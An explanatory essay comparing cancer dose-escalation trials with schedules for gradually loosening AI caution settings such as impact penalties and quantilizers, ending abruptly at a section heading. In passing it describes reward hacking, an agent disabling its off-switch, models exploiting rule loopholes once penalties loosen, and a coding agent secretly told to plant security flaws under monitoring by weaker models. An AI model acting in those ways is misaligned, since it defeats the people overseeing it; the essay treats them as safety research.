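# Dose-escalation trials as a model for loosening AI caution in steps

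## The shared problem: raising a level when its harm is unknown

Dose escalation is the standard way to find a usable dose of a new drug in people. Doctors give a small dose to a few patients, watch them for harm, and give the next few a larger dose if the small one went well. Nobody knows beforehand how harmful the larger dose will be. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar decision when they start a system on a very cautious setting and must choose when and how far to loosen it. Medical statisticians have worked on rules for such decisions for decades, and some trials have gone badly wrong, so AI designers have a record to learn from. That record may not apply to AI, though, because the rules depend on facts about drugs and patients that may not hold for AI systems.

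### Why hold an AI system back, and why let go

Designers can rarely write down everything people want from a system, so they give it a proxy objective, a measurable goal that only approximates what people want, such as a score learned from human ratings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the case where the proxy reward for some action far exceeds its true reward. A system that maximizes the proxy may then settle on high-scoring behaviour that serves people badly.

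More capable systems can do more damage with the same flawed goal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider simple goals such as filtering the spam in one account or curing one person's cancer. A weak system would probably pursue these as intended. A very powerful one could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient. Designers could add exceptions to the goal, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone, but more powerful systems need more exceptions. The alternative is to limit how far the system may depart from safe default behaviour, whatever its goal. A caution setting is a number that sets this limit.

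However, an AI that changes nothing is useless. Armstrong and Levinstein want low *negative* impact, which they cannot define in advance. A similar problem arises in training present-day systems. The usual remedy for a proxy that loses accuracy is to penalize the system for straying from its initial behaviour, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this penalty also limits how much the system can learn. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a system kept close to a mediocre starting point stays mediocre, while one allowed to stray further can exploit the errors in its proxy. Designers want a setting between the two but do not know where it lies.

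### Four caution settings

An impact penalty subtracts from the proxy objective an amount proportional to how much the AI changes the world or its own options. Armstrong and Levinstein write this as U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the size of the change compared with a world in which the AI was never turned on, and μ is the weight on that change. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews several of the many candidates for R, including the change in how well the AI could pursue a range of other goals and the loss of its ability to reach other states of the world.

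A KL budget limits how far the AI's behaviour may diverge statistically from a base policy, the trusted or ordinary behaviour it starts from. The limit is on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/p₀) over the AI's own outputs, where p is the AI's probability of producing an output and p₀ is the base policy's. In practice, designers often penalize divergence instead of capping it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective for language models as maximizing the average of reward − λ·KL, so a smaller λ lets the model diverge further.

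A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of actions drawn from the base policy, instead of picking the best one. At q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q shrinks it acts more like an ordinary maximizer. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her main bound, which is that the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base policy when q = 0.1 and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01.

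A pessimistic agent chooses actions by their value under the worst model of the world that is still plausible. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until together they cover more than a share β of its belief. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. At β = 0.95 the agent is "95% pessimistic". A higher β adds less likely models, some with worse outcomes.

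Designers loosen a system by lowering μ, λ, q or β, but by raising a KL budget. To match the comparison with doses, a higher level here always means a looser setting, even when the underlying number is lower. The ladder is the ordered list of levels to try, from safest to loosest. Armstrong and Levinstein considered moving up such a ladder by lowering μ until the AI did something useful, but doubted that this was safe.

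None of these scales measures harm. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 multiplies Taylor's ceiling on cost by ten, but the actual cost might rise by much less. A change with a small KL divergence can still do great harm if it affects a few rare decisions that matter a great deal. Milligrams have the same defect, because a doctor can measure a dose precisely and still have little idea what it will do.

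### What a Phase I trial does

A Phase I trial is the first test of a new drug in people. Trials of cancer drugs enrol patients, who may need the drug to work, while trials of other drugs often use healthy volunteers. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, set out the traditional reasoning for drugs that poison tumour cells. A larger dose both harms and helps more patients, so a dose with no side effects probably does nothing for the tumour. The trial therefore aims for the strongest dose with tolerable harm. Too much caution also hurts patients, because those on the lowest doses enter a risky trial and get a treatment too weak to help them. O'Quigley and Conaway argue that the standard designs give more patients than necessary the wrong dose, usually one that is too low.

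Investigators measure harm by counting dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), which are side effects they have defined in advance as severe enough to count against raising the dose. *A novel Phase I clinical trial design with unequal cohort sizes* (2024) describes DLTs as toxicities that prevent further treatment. The target rate is the share of patients with a DLT that investigators are willing to accept. O'Quigley and Conaway list 20, 25 and 33 percent as common choices.

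The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose whose DLT rate is closest to the target rate. Suppose four doses would cause DLTs in 4, 11, 28 and 45 percent of patients, and the target is 25 percent. The third dose is the MTD, although it exceeds the target. O'Quigley and Conaway also give the more familiar description, the highest dose with an acceptable rate of toxicity. Someone who read that strictly would choose the second dose. For a cancer drug the difference is small. Someone who applies the MTD to an AI system, where the harm might be much worse than a DLT, should probably decide which definition they mean.

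In the simple model behind the DLT rate, each patient has a threshold dose and will have a DLT if and only if the dose given reaches it. The DLT rate at a given dose is then the share of the population whose threshold is at or below that dose. The trial is therefore used to estimate a percentile of the whole population's thresholds from a small number of patients, sometimes as few as 16.

Those few arrive in cohorts, small groups that each receive one dose level before the next decision. The next cohort gets a lower dose if too many members of the current one have DLTs, and a higher dose if they tolerate the drug well. The decision also depends on the observation window, the period after dosing in which a DLT counts. The length of this window can be hard to work out from a protocol. *TrialDesignBench* (2026), a test of how well language models design Phase I trials, includes a warning that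 check-ups every three weeks for nine weeks make a window of 63 days, not 21. It also distinguishes trials that wait for the full window before raising the dose from trials that open the next dose earlier.

A longer observation window catches more late harm but slows the trial. In simulations, *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* (2026) lengthened the window from 8 to 16 weeks. For a method that estimates how long side effects take to appear, the fraction above the MTD fell from 0.332 to 0.230, with little further gain after 12 to 14 weeks. The point at which the gain levelled off presumably depends on how late the simulated side effects appeared. A drug with slower side effects would need a longer window, and investigators testing a new drug may not know that its side effects are slow.

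### Matching the terms

| Phase I trial | Loosening an AI system |
|---|---|
| Dose | Caution setting (higher means looser) |
| Patient | One deployment or task episode |
| DLT | Observed harm of a kind defined in advance |
| Target rate | Share of episodes with such harm that the designers accept |
| Cohort | Batch of episodes at one level before the next decision |
| Observation window | Time in which harm must appear in order to count |
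| MTD | Loosest acceptable setting |

The comparison is weakest in the row that matches patients to episodes. A patient is both the unit of the experiment and the person who gets hurt, so the doctor knows whom to examine. An episode is also a unit, but its harm may fall on someone who had no part in it. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician with experience of clinical trials, makes the related point that drug development has little or no history of harming people other than its customers, whereas AI may well harm bystanders. A count of harm per episode could miss harm to bystanders entirely.

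### What dose escalation takes for granted

Dose escalation depends on five assumptions: harm rises with the dose, harm appears within the observation window, subjects are independent of each other, the drug stays the same, and some harm is acceptable.

Cancer researchers generally assume that toxicity rises with dose, as *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model-Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (2025) notes. This lets investigators treat a well-tolerated dose as evidence that all lower doses are safe, and a toxic dose as a reason to avoid all higher ones. For AI, the assumption is shaky even at the cautious end, because the most cautious level may not be the safest. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car about to enter a curve, where "do nothing" means a crash. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

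Harm may increase at higher levels without any warning at lower ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once something optimizes for it. These forms tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. The adversarial form, in which another agent or a product of the system's own optimization works against the designers' goal, is especially hard to observe at low levels. A designer who fits a curve to the harm at low levels would therefore be using one kind of failure to predict another.

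Harm can appear late in both fields. Pharmacology gives drug developers some idea of how long to wait for it, but AI designers have no equivalent. Naiff and Goel face this problem when they define impact. Some measures compare the world after an action with the world after inaction, and the comparison has to cover enough time to include delayed effects. Naiff and Goel have no general rule for how long that is.

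Independence means that one patient's reaction does not affect the next patient's. Copies of an AI system share the same flaws, so a hundred episodes may provide much less information than a hundred patients. The effects of separate episodes can also add up. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact even if none does alone. A tally of harm in each episode would show nothing wrong until the combined impact was already large.

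A drug stays the same molecule throughout a trial, but developers update AI systems all the time, and training with a looser KL penalty produces a different model rather than a larger dose of the old one. The physician's essay points out that drug makers must repeat their testing when the product or its intended use changes. An AI developer who followed that rule would have to ask whether each step is a higher dose of the same drug or a new drug.

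Small trials are possible because they accept some harm. At a target rate of 25 percent, a handful of patients will often reveal a bad dose. Seriously ill patients may accept those odds, but healthy volunteers have no reason to. If designers can tolerate harm in only one episode in a thousand, they learn almost nothing from small cohorts. The physician's essay uses the statistical "rule of three," under which n trials without an event give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. This is easier for AI, since many kinds of episode are cheap to run. That advantage disappears for a catastrophe, which has no sensible target rate because it is a harm so large or irreversible that the trial cannot continue after it.

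### How far others have taken the comparison

Several writers have compared AI testing with drug testing, mostly at the level of the whole approval process. *Certified Safe* (2024) uses the approval of drugs and aircraft as a model for regulating frontier AI. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, map the phases of drug research onto medical software. In their Phase 1, the counterpart of finding the best dose is tuning the software, for example by choosing a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms. They do not propose approaching that threshold in steps under a limit on harm. They also say that their framework has limitations for systems that keep learning, since a change in the system may force several phases to start again at the same time.

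Jacqueline You, Tina Hernandez-Boussard and three colleagues published a more recent framework for hospitals in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes its four phases. In the first, the AI runs on old records or in "silent mode", where clinicians and patients never see its predictions. In the second, it processes live data with little visibility to staff. The third compares it with current care across several clinical settings, and the fourth is continued monitoring. This is a sensible way to introduce hospital software, but it isn't dose escalation. The AI's audience and its influence on care grow over the phases, but each phase tests something different, whereas a dose-escalation trial measures how much harm is done at each successive level.

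The schemes most similar to an escalation ladder come from software engineering and laboratory automation, and they don't draw on dose-finding. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes four tiers of autonomy for AI agents that release software. An agent moves from recommending to acting with approval after 85 percent accuracy over 30 decisions, and reaches the top tier after 100 deployments with a 95 percent success rate and no policy violations. *Safe-SDL* (2026), on laboratories run by AI, requires a record without incidents before each step up, typically hundreds of successful operations. Both improve on a designer's hunch by setting a numerical threshold, but meeting it is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 100 deployments without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of about 3 in 100, and that estimate applies only to the old tier, where the agent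 had less autonomy.

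## Turning down an impact penalty until the AI does something useful

Armstrong and Levinstein describe, then largely reject, the proposal closest to dose escalation. Designers begin with an impact penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then gradually lower it until the AI takes an action that furthers its goal. This is like a trial that starts at a dose with no effect and stops at the first dose that works.

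Investigators in a cancer trial keep raising the dose until they reach their target rate of side effects. The designers in Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal would stop much earlier, so they wouldn't have to accept any particular rate of harm. But they would need a penalty level at which the AI is both useful and safe.

### Two ways the dial could fail

The first problem is that designers don't know the right weight for the penalty, so they don't know how fast to approach it. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine designers lowering the penalty a million times while the AI does nothing, then lowering it once more and skipping the safe settings to reach a dangerous one. The million uneventful trials would have given them no warning.

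The more serious problem is that there may be no setting at which the AI is both useful and safe. Once people can see that the AI has done something, news and commentary about it may affect economic policy or AI development. If every visible action has such large effects, the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore turn to designs that exempt a chosen effect from the penalty, such as the content of one message. They concede that the message could still be dangerous.

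*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a common way to tune the weight on an impact penalty, which is to start high and reduce it until the agent behaves as desired. The paper warns that lowering the weight by a fixed amount each time might always take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Smaller steps would solve this if some range of weights makes the agent both useful and safe. Whether such a range exists depends on the plans available to the AI, and a short piece of algebra shows how.

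### When one plan overtakes another

The algebra comes from TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alexander Turner, who was also the lead author of the experiments described below. In the post, an agent chooses among plans. Each plan has a utility u, which is its score on the proxy objective, and an impact I. The agent picks the plan with the highest value of

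u − I/R

where R is the impact allowance. A larger R shrinks the penalty, so raising R means moving up the ladder. (Armstrong and Levinstein use R for the impact itself. Here 1/R does the work of their weight μ.)

Suppose plan B has more utility and more impact than plan A. The agent prefers B when

u_B − I_B/R > u_A − I_A/R

and rearranging gives

R > (I_B − I_A) / (u_B − u_A).

Plan B therefore overtakes plan A once the allowance exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility. TurnTrout illustrates this with odd jobs, using hours for impact and dollars for utility. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The route pays $11.25 an hour on average, but it pays only $25 more than the lawn for three more hours, or about $8.33 for each extra hour. Someone choosing between the two should take the route only if they value their time at less than $8.33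 an hour.

Suppose an agent has three options. It can do nothing (utility 0, impact 0), carry out a useful plan (utility 0.5, impact 1) or cause a catastrophe (utility 1, impact 10). The catastrophe has the highest utility because the proxy objective is flawed. The useful plan overtakes doing nothing at R = 1/0.5 = 2, and the catastrophe overtakes the useful plan at R = 9/0.5 = 18. Designers who start near zero and raise R slowly will see the agent do nothing until R passes 2, and then have a wide range in which it carries out the useful plan.

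If the catastrophe has an impact of 1.5 instead of 10, that range disappears. The agent starts to prefer the catastrophe to doing nothing at R = 1.5, but the useful plan only beats doing nothing from R = 2, so the agent never chooses it. This is Armstrong and Levinstein's jump from "nothing" to "dangerous", and the designers cannot avoid it by taking smaller steps.

The two cases differ in how much impact the catastrophe has per unit of utility. It has 10 units in the first case and 1.5 in the second, while the useful plan has 2 in both. With these three options, the agent will only ever choose the useful plan if that plan has less impact per unit of utility than the catastrophe.

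Step size matters when the useful plan is penalized only slightly less than a catastrophic one. With a catastrophe of impact 2.2, the useful plan scores highest from R = 2 and the catastrophe from R = 2.4. Designers who try R = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 will see the AI do nothing twice and then cause a catastrophe. Lindner and colleagues describe this failure, and smaller steps would prevent it here.

The same algebra applies to the worry that any visible action has large effects. Suppose that acting at all adds 10 units of impact. In the first example, the useful plan then has an impact of 11 and the catastrophe 20. The AI would choose the catastrophe from R = 20, but would not have chosen the useful plan until R = 22, so no safe range is left. Any fixed addition above 8 units would have removed it. The catastrophe is as harmful as before, but the measure no longer separates it clearly from ordinary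 work.

Such a fixed penalty could easily arise in practice. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a very close election. They think this should count as low impact, because nobody could have predicted it. Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, so an agent that moves at all ends up in a very different world from one that stays still. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the differences its actions make. If designers then lower the penalty so that the agent can act, the measure may not distinguish harmless effects, such as a slight change in the weather, from harmful ones, such as a hurricane.

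### How much room there is before a catastrophe

In practice designers won't have a list of all the plans and their impacts. TurnTrout therefore asks what they could prove from a few rough estimates. Let R_sat be an allowance by which the agent is sure to have found a satisfactory plan, and R_cat an allowance below which no catastrophe can be its best option. The agent's set of plans is α-buffered if

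R_cat / R_sat ≥ 1 + α, with α above zero.

In the first worked example the ratio is 18/2 = 9, so α is 8.

The buffer also limits the size of each step. If the agent has not yet found a satisfactory plan, R must still be below R_sat, so multiplying R by at most 1 + α keeps it below R_cat. With α = 1, designers can keep doubling the allowance until the agent does something useful, as long as they recognize a satisfactory result and stop.

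TurnTrout's Theorem 11 gives a way to guarantee a buffer without listing the plans. Let utility run from 0 to 1. Designers need four estimates:

- I_cat, the smallest impact that any catastrophe could have
- I_sat, the largest impact of any reasonable plan, leaving out plans that another plan beats on utility without extra impact
- u_high and u_low, the utilities of the best and worst reasonable plans

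The best reasonable plan beats everything below the reasonable range by at least u_high − u_low, and it adds at most I_sat in impact. By the overtaking rule, the agent must have reached the reasonable range by

R_sat = I_sat / (u_high − u_low).

For a catastrophe to beat a reasonable plan, it must add at least I_cat − I_sat in impact, and it can gain at most 1 − u_low in utility. It therefore cannot win before

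R_cat = (I_cat − I_sat) / (1 − u_low).

The refined version of the theorem guarantees an α-buffer whenever the second number is at least 1 + α times the first. A simpler, weaker version replaces R_cat with I_cat, which amounts to comparing the catastrophe with doing nothing.

TurnTrout illustrates both versions with catastrophes that have at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans, and a utility gap of 0.3 between the best and worst reasonable plans. In the simple version the ratio is 10 × 0.3 = 3, so α is 2, as the post states. For the refined version TurnTrout adds that the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, which makes the ratio 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5. TurnTrout calls this "4.5-buffering", but the post defines α as one less than the ratio, so it should be 3.5. One of the post's exercises applies the definition correctly. With utilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and an impact ratio of 10,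 the formula gives 3.6, and the post's answer is 2.6-buffering. The slip makes little difference to TurnTrout's argument, since he describes even a 2-buffer as probably more than enough. But someone who used α to set the largest step would allow a factor of 5.5, when the theorem supports only 4.5.

The theorem is useful because it shows that designers need to know how much more impact the mildest catastrophe has than ordinary useful work. They don't need to know how badly the proxy objective overvalues a particular catastrophe, since the formula already assumes the maximum utility of 1. TurnTrout admits that any argument about relative impact will be informal, but thinks it better to argue informally about the right quantity than to assume that the penalty is "probably severe enough".

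Theorem 11 requires designers to know a great deal in advance. A doctor in the same position would start a trial knowing that the lethal dose was at least ten times the effective one. Investigators run trials of new drugs partly because they don't yet know this kind of thing about people. Theorem 11 therefore works best as a condition that designers must justify before they begin. They can't learn whether it holds by raising R and seeing nothing go wrong, because in both worked examples the agent does nothing below R = 1.5.

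### Where to start, and whether a cap would be safer

The post closes with an exercise in which a team has a proven 1-buffer and plans to start at R = 1, raising it modestly until the agent gives good results. The reader has to work out why this might still be unsafe. TurnTrout answers that the buffer only limits the ratio between two settings, and R = 1 might already lie above both. Investigators picking the first dose of a new drug also have to consider whether their starting point is already too high.

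TurnTrout suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time, which ties the scale to an action that people consider harmless. This could be very slow, because if a useful plan needs an allowance of a million paperclips, the designers must take a million steps, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's nightmare. Doubling R each time would take only 20 steps, but it is safe only if they can show that the buffer is at least 1. They have to justify any faster schedule from the impact ratio.

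They must also trust the measure for the paperclip. If the measure adds a large fixed amount for any action, making even one paperclip will have a large measured impact. The first setting that allows it would then be much looser than it sounds.

Donald Hobson, commenting under the post, objected to penalties altogether. If the AI finds a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, a penalty proportional to impact won't stop it, and the plan probably involves taking over the universe. Hobson preferred a cap, with the agent maximizing utility among plans whose impact is at most R. TurnTrout replied that utility ranges only from 0 to 1, that there is no problem if Theorem 11 holds, and that there are good theoretical reasons to avoid caps, but didn't give those reasons in the reply.

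This answers Hobson's example as stated, but the problem returns if designers rescale the utilities to run from 0 to 1, as they can with any finite scale. If a catastrophe scores 10^1000 times as much as useful work, it will get a utility of 1 after rescaling and the useful work will get almost 0. This makes the gap u_high − u_low tiny, and Theorem 11 no longer guarantees anything unless the catastrophe's impact is correspondingly enormous. TurnTrout's reply is right if its stated condition holds, but that condition would probably fail in the case Hobson describes.

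The worked examples show when each approach is better. Under a cap, a plan becomes available as soon as R reaches its impact, whatever its utility:

| Useful plan | Catastrophe | Useful range with a penalty | Useful range with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility 0.5, impact 1 | Utility 1, impact 10 | R from 2 to 18 | R from 1 to 10 |
| Utility 0.5, impact 1 | Utility 1, impact 1.5 | None | R from 1 to 1.5 |
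| Utility 0.9, impact 1 | Utility 1, impact 10 | R from about 1.1 to 90 | R from 1 to 10 |

In the last row, the useful plan already earns most of the available utility, so the agent has little to gain from the catastrophe, and the penalty has a much wider range of workable settings than the cap. In the second row, the catastrophe gives a lot of extra utility for little extra impact, and only the cap has any workable settings. Designers who suspect that their proxy objective badly overvalues some catastrophe therefore have a reason to prefer Hobson's cap. They still have to set it within the right range, and a range from 1 to 1.5 is easy to miss.

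### Measured impact can rise smoothly while harm jumps

This algebra concerns measured impact, and TurnTrout assumes a good measure, one that scores catastrophes much higher than reasonable plans. If the measure is poor, harm can increase suddenly even when designers raise R slowly and measured impact rises slowly with it.

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant. Its reward depends on how much the plant produces, and its penalty on the mass of waste released. Some reactions give off harmless waste such as oxygen, while others give off poison. Since the penalty counts only mass, the AI will choose a toxic reaction if it produces the most for a given mass of waste. They conclude that no penalty weight solves this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one risks a release of poison.

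Suppose the plant first runs a reaction that releases 10 tonnes of oxygen. At the next setting, it switches to a more productive reaction that releases 11 tonnes of poison. Measured impact has risen by only 10 percent, but the harm has gone from none to disastrous. An engineer who watched only the tonnage would see the system changing gradually with each step.

A measure can also miss harm that is far away. The experiments below use attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. A June 2021 note in *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a summary of this work, says that the method suits agents that physically interact with nearby objects. If such an agent breaks something close by, it also loses some of its own options, which the penalty reflects. An effect on the other side of the world may not change the agent's options.

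Doctors have the same problem with doses in milligrams, and they deal with it by examining the patient. A designer who turns down an impact penalty similarly needs a check for harm that does not rely on the penalty's own measure. Theorem 11 provides no such check, because it assumes that the measure ranks catastrophes correctly.

### What happened when researchers varied the weight

Between 2019 and 2020, Turner and his coauthors tested AUP in simple simulated worlds. The agent has a main goal and one or more auxiliary goals, which can be random. At each step, the penalty compares how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary goals after acting with how well it could after doing nothing. The designers multiply this penalty by a weight λ, so a lower λ restrains the agent less.

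*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested an impact penalty, weighted by λ, in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent must reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner where it can't be retrieved. When λ was small, the agent pushed the crate into the corner. When λ was above 1, it never reached the goal in any world that had one. This follows from how the penalty was scaled. The episode ends at the goal, so the agent loses all ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, and the scaled penalty for this is exactly 1 before weighting by λ. The agent's net reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, which is negative once λ exceeds 1. Turner and colleagues concluded that designers can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent does something effective.

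That conclusion holds for the crate, but the results were less encouraging in a world with an off-switch. There, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and fail. The simplest version of AUP did this only when λ was above 1, and at those settings it would not have finished the ordinary tasks. No single λ worked in all five worlds for this version, and someone who found a good setting with the crate would have been misled about the switch. A version that looked several steps ahead passed all five tests at λ = 0.67, so a better measure of impact fixed the problem in this case.

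The next study gives something closer to a dose-response curve. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), used SafeLife, a game built on the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked places. It got no reward for leaving existing green patterns alone, and the researchers scored side effects by how much it disturbed them. As a rule of thumb, disturbing one pattern adds about 4 to the score. They trained separate agents at four penalty weights and compared them with an agent trained without a penalty:

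| Final penalty weight | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |

At the strictest setting, the agent stopped moving. As the penalty got weaker, reward and side effects rose together, with no sudden jump between the settings tested. At a weight of 0.1, the agent already earned most of the reward. Removing the penalty altogether added less than 2 percent to the reward and nearly doubled the side effects. Designers who kept weakening the penalty as long as performance improved would have removed it, even though that step gained by far the least reward relative to the side effects it added.

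The curve is reassuring about the average, but each figure averages 100 episodes from each of 15 training runs, so it could hide a rare disaster. The game also had no catastrophe in the sense used here, since the worst the agent could do was spoil some green cells and start again. The curve is therefore weak evidence against the kind of jump Armstrong and Levinstein fear.

Turner and colleagues proposed lowering the penalty, but in the experiment they raised it during training from almost nothing to its final weight, so the agents became more cautious over time. They could do this because mistakes in a simulation do no harm, but they warn that an AUP agent can still make harmful mistakes while it learns. Each row of the table also describes a newly trained agent, rather than a cautious agent whose penalty was lowered step by step.

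### Penalties since 2025

Researchers still often choose the penalty's weight by hand. In *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), agents learned to change one thing in their surroundings without disturbing the rest, with a weight of 10 for two training methods and 2 for a third. Newer experiments on language models have tested how much a penalty reduces usefulness. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents from different teams could grant each other favours, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among favours from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, so part of the gain in safety came from agents helping less.

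*RLVP* (2026) had a better result with a penalty on individual harmful steps. In one experiment, the penalty brought rule violations close to zero while the agent still succeeded at most of its tasks. The agent took roughly as many actions as before, so it had not become passive. In a separate test, on tasks that a small model rarely solved, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth. The model succeeded about 10 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent without the penalty, a difference well within the noise. But it succeeded so rarely even without the penalty that this test could hardly have detected a loss of usefulness.

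A heavier penalty does not necessarily change a model's objective. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) had models search for loopholes in systems of rules, with points deducted for listed outcomes such as a suspended account. The researchers varied the deductions from zero to 20 times their normal size. Larger deductions narrowed or slowed the search for loopholes, but the models went on optimizing the same objective. Good behaviour under a strict penalty may therefore come from a model that would exploit loopholes once the penalty was loosened enough.

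The most direct successor to the dial is a method that turns it automatically. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that AUP gives designers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety. In their method, several weaker AI models score each action that a stronger agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a safe default action, such as doing nothing. After each action the system observes the loss, which is 0 if no harm occurred and at most 1, and updates the weight:

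new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

Here η is the step size and the target is the average loss that the designers will accept. With η = 0.1 and a target of 5 percent, each harmless action lowers λ by 0.005 and each fully harmful one raises it by 0.095. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to reverse the increase from one fully harmful action.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss will approach the target or fall below it, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof depends on a weight λ_safe at which the agent always takes the default action, which by assumption does no harm. The controller can't push λ far above that point, because the losses stop there. Over n actions, the total loss can exceed n times the target by at most

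(λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1.

Under this formula, if λ_safe is 1 and η is 0.1, a system with a loose start at λ = 0 could exceed the target by up to 11 units of loss, compared with at most one if it starts at λ_safe. Dose escalation would require starting at λ_safe, but Overman and Bayati started their runs on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games with labelled ethical violations, at λ = 0. As in SafeLife, they could do so because the harm was simulated. In one game, the agent's violation rate over 100 steps was 6.2 percent, against a target of 5 percent. They think the run was too short for the effect of the loose start to wear off.

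They also tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each problem, a coding agent wrote three patches, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Without a penalty, 55 percent of the chosen patches contained a flaw, and 29 percent of the problems were solved. When the controller was set to a target of 5 percent flawed patches, 5.0 percent had a flaw, but the share of problems solved fell to 14.3 percent. That is only slightly better than the default of always choosing the quickest and safest patch, which would have solved 12 percent.

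This is closer to a dose-escalation rule than anything in the 2017 proposal, since the system loosens after harmless outcomes, tightens after harmful ones and aims for a stated rate of harm. It learns from losses as they happen, so it avoids TurnTrout's need to estimate an impact ratio but cannot prevent the jump in the second worked example. If a small reduction in λ makes a catastrophe the agent's best option, the system will tighten only after the catastrophe. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring of individual actions. Setting the target to zero would not help, because a harmless action would then leave λ unchanged, and a system that started at its safest setting would stay there indefinitely, doing nothing.

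## The 3+3 design: a fixed rule for groups of three

Overman and Bayati's controller changes its setting slightly after every action. Most cancer trials follow a much cruder rule called the 3+3 design. It changes the dose only after three or six patients, and investigators can apply it without a computer. The name refers to the two groups of three patients that may receive each dose.

### How the rule works

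Before the trial, investigators choose a ladder of doses, define a DLT and set the observation window. They usually start at the lowest dose and repeat these steps:

1. Treat three patients and wait for the observation window to end.
2. If none of them has a DLT, go up one level.
3. If one has a DLT, treat three more patients at the same level, and go up only if none of the new three has one.
4. If two or more patients at a level have DLTs, stop raising the dose.

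The MTD is the highest level at which no more than one patient in six had a DLT. If only three patients have been treated at the level below the stopping point, some protocols treat three more there as a check, while others accept that level as the MTD without them.

The trial in *Liposomal irinotecan (HR070803) in combination with 5-fluorouracil and leucovorin* used this rule with four dose levels, from 60 to 120 milligrams per square metre of body surface, and a 28-day window. With no DLTs, such a trial needs 12 patients and at least 16 weeks to test all four levels.

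Investigators can stop a trial even when the rule would allow a higher dose. In *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, Chow, Santana-Davila and colleagues (2017) gave thyroid cancer patients a fixed dose of the drug pazopanib with radioactive iodine, and planned to raise the iodine in steps. The first patient had a DLT (an irregular heartbeat with severe fatigue), so they enlarged the first cohort to six. They reported no second DLT, so the rule alone would have allowed them to raise the iodine dose, but they stopped because other serious side effects had appeared and few patients were enrolling.

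Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace the 3+3 rule to a chapter from a course held in Brussels in May 1972. They suspect that it survives simply because it is easy to explain. In 2015, Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau reported in *Statistical controversies in clinical research* that more than 95 percent of published Phase I trials used it. More recent counts are lower, at about 80 percent of solid-tumour trials that enrolled between 2010 and 2020 and about 74 percent of cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022.

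How often trials use the 3+3 also depends on the kind of drug. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) found that 49 percent of 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs used the standard 3+3. Another 42 percent used accelerated titration, which starts with one patient per level and switches to the 3+3 once side effects appear.

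### The chance of going up

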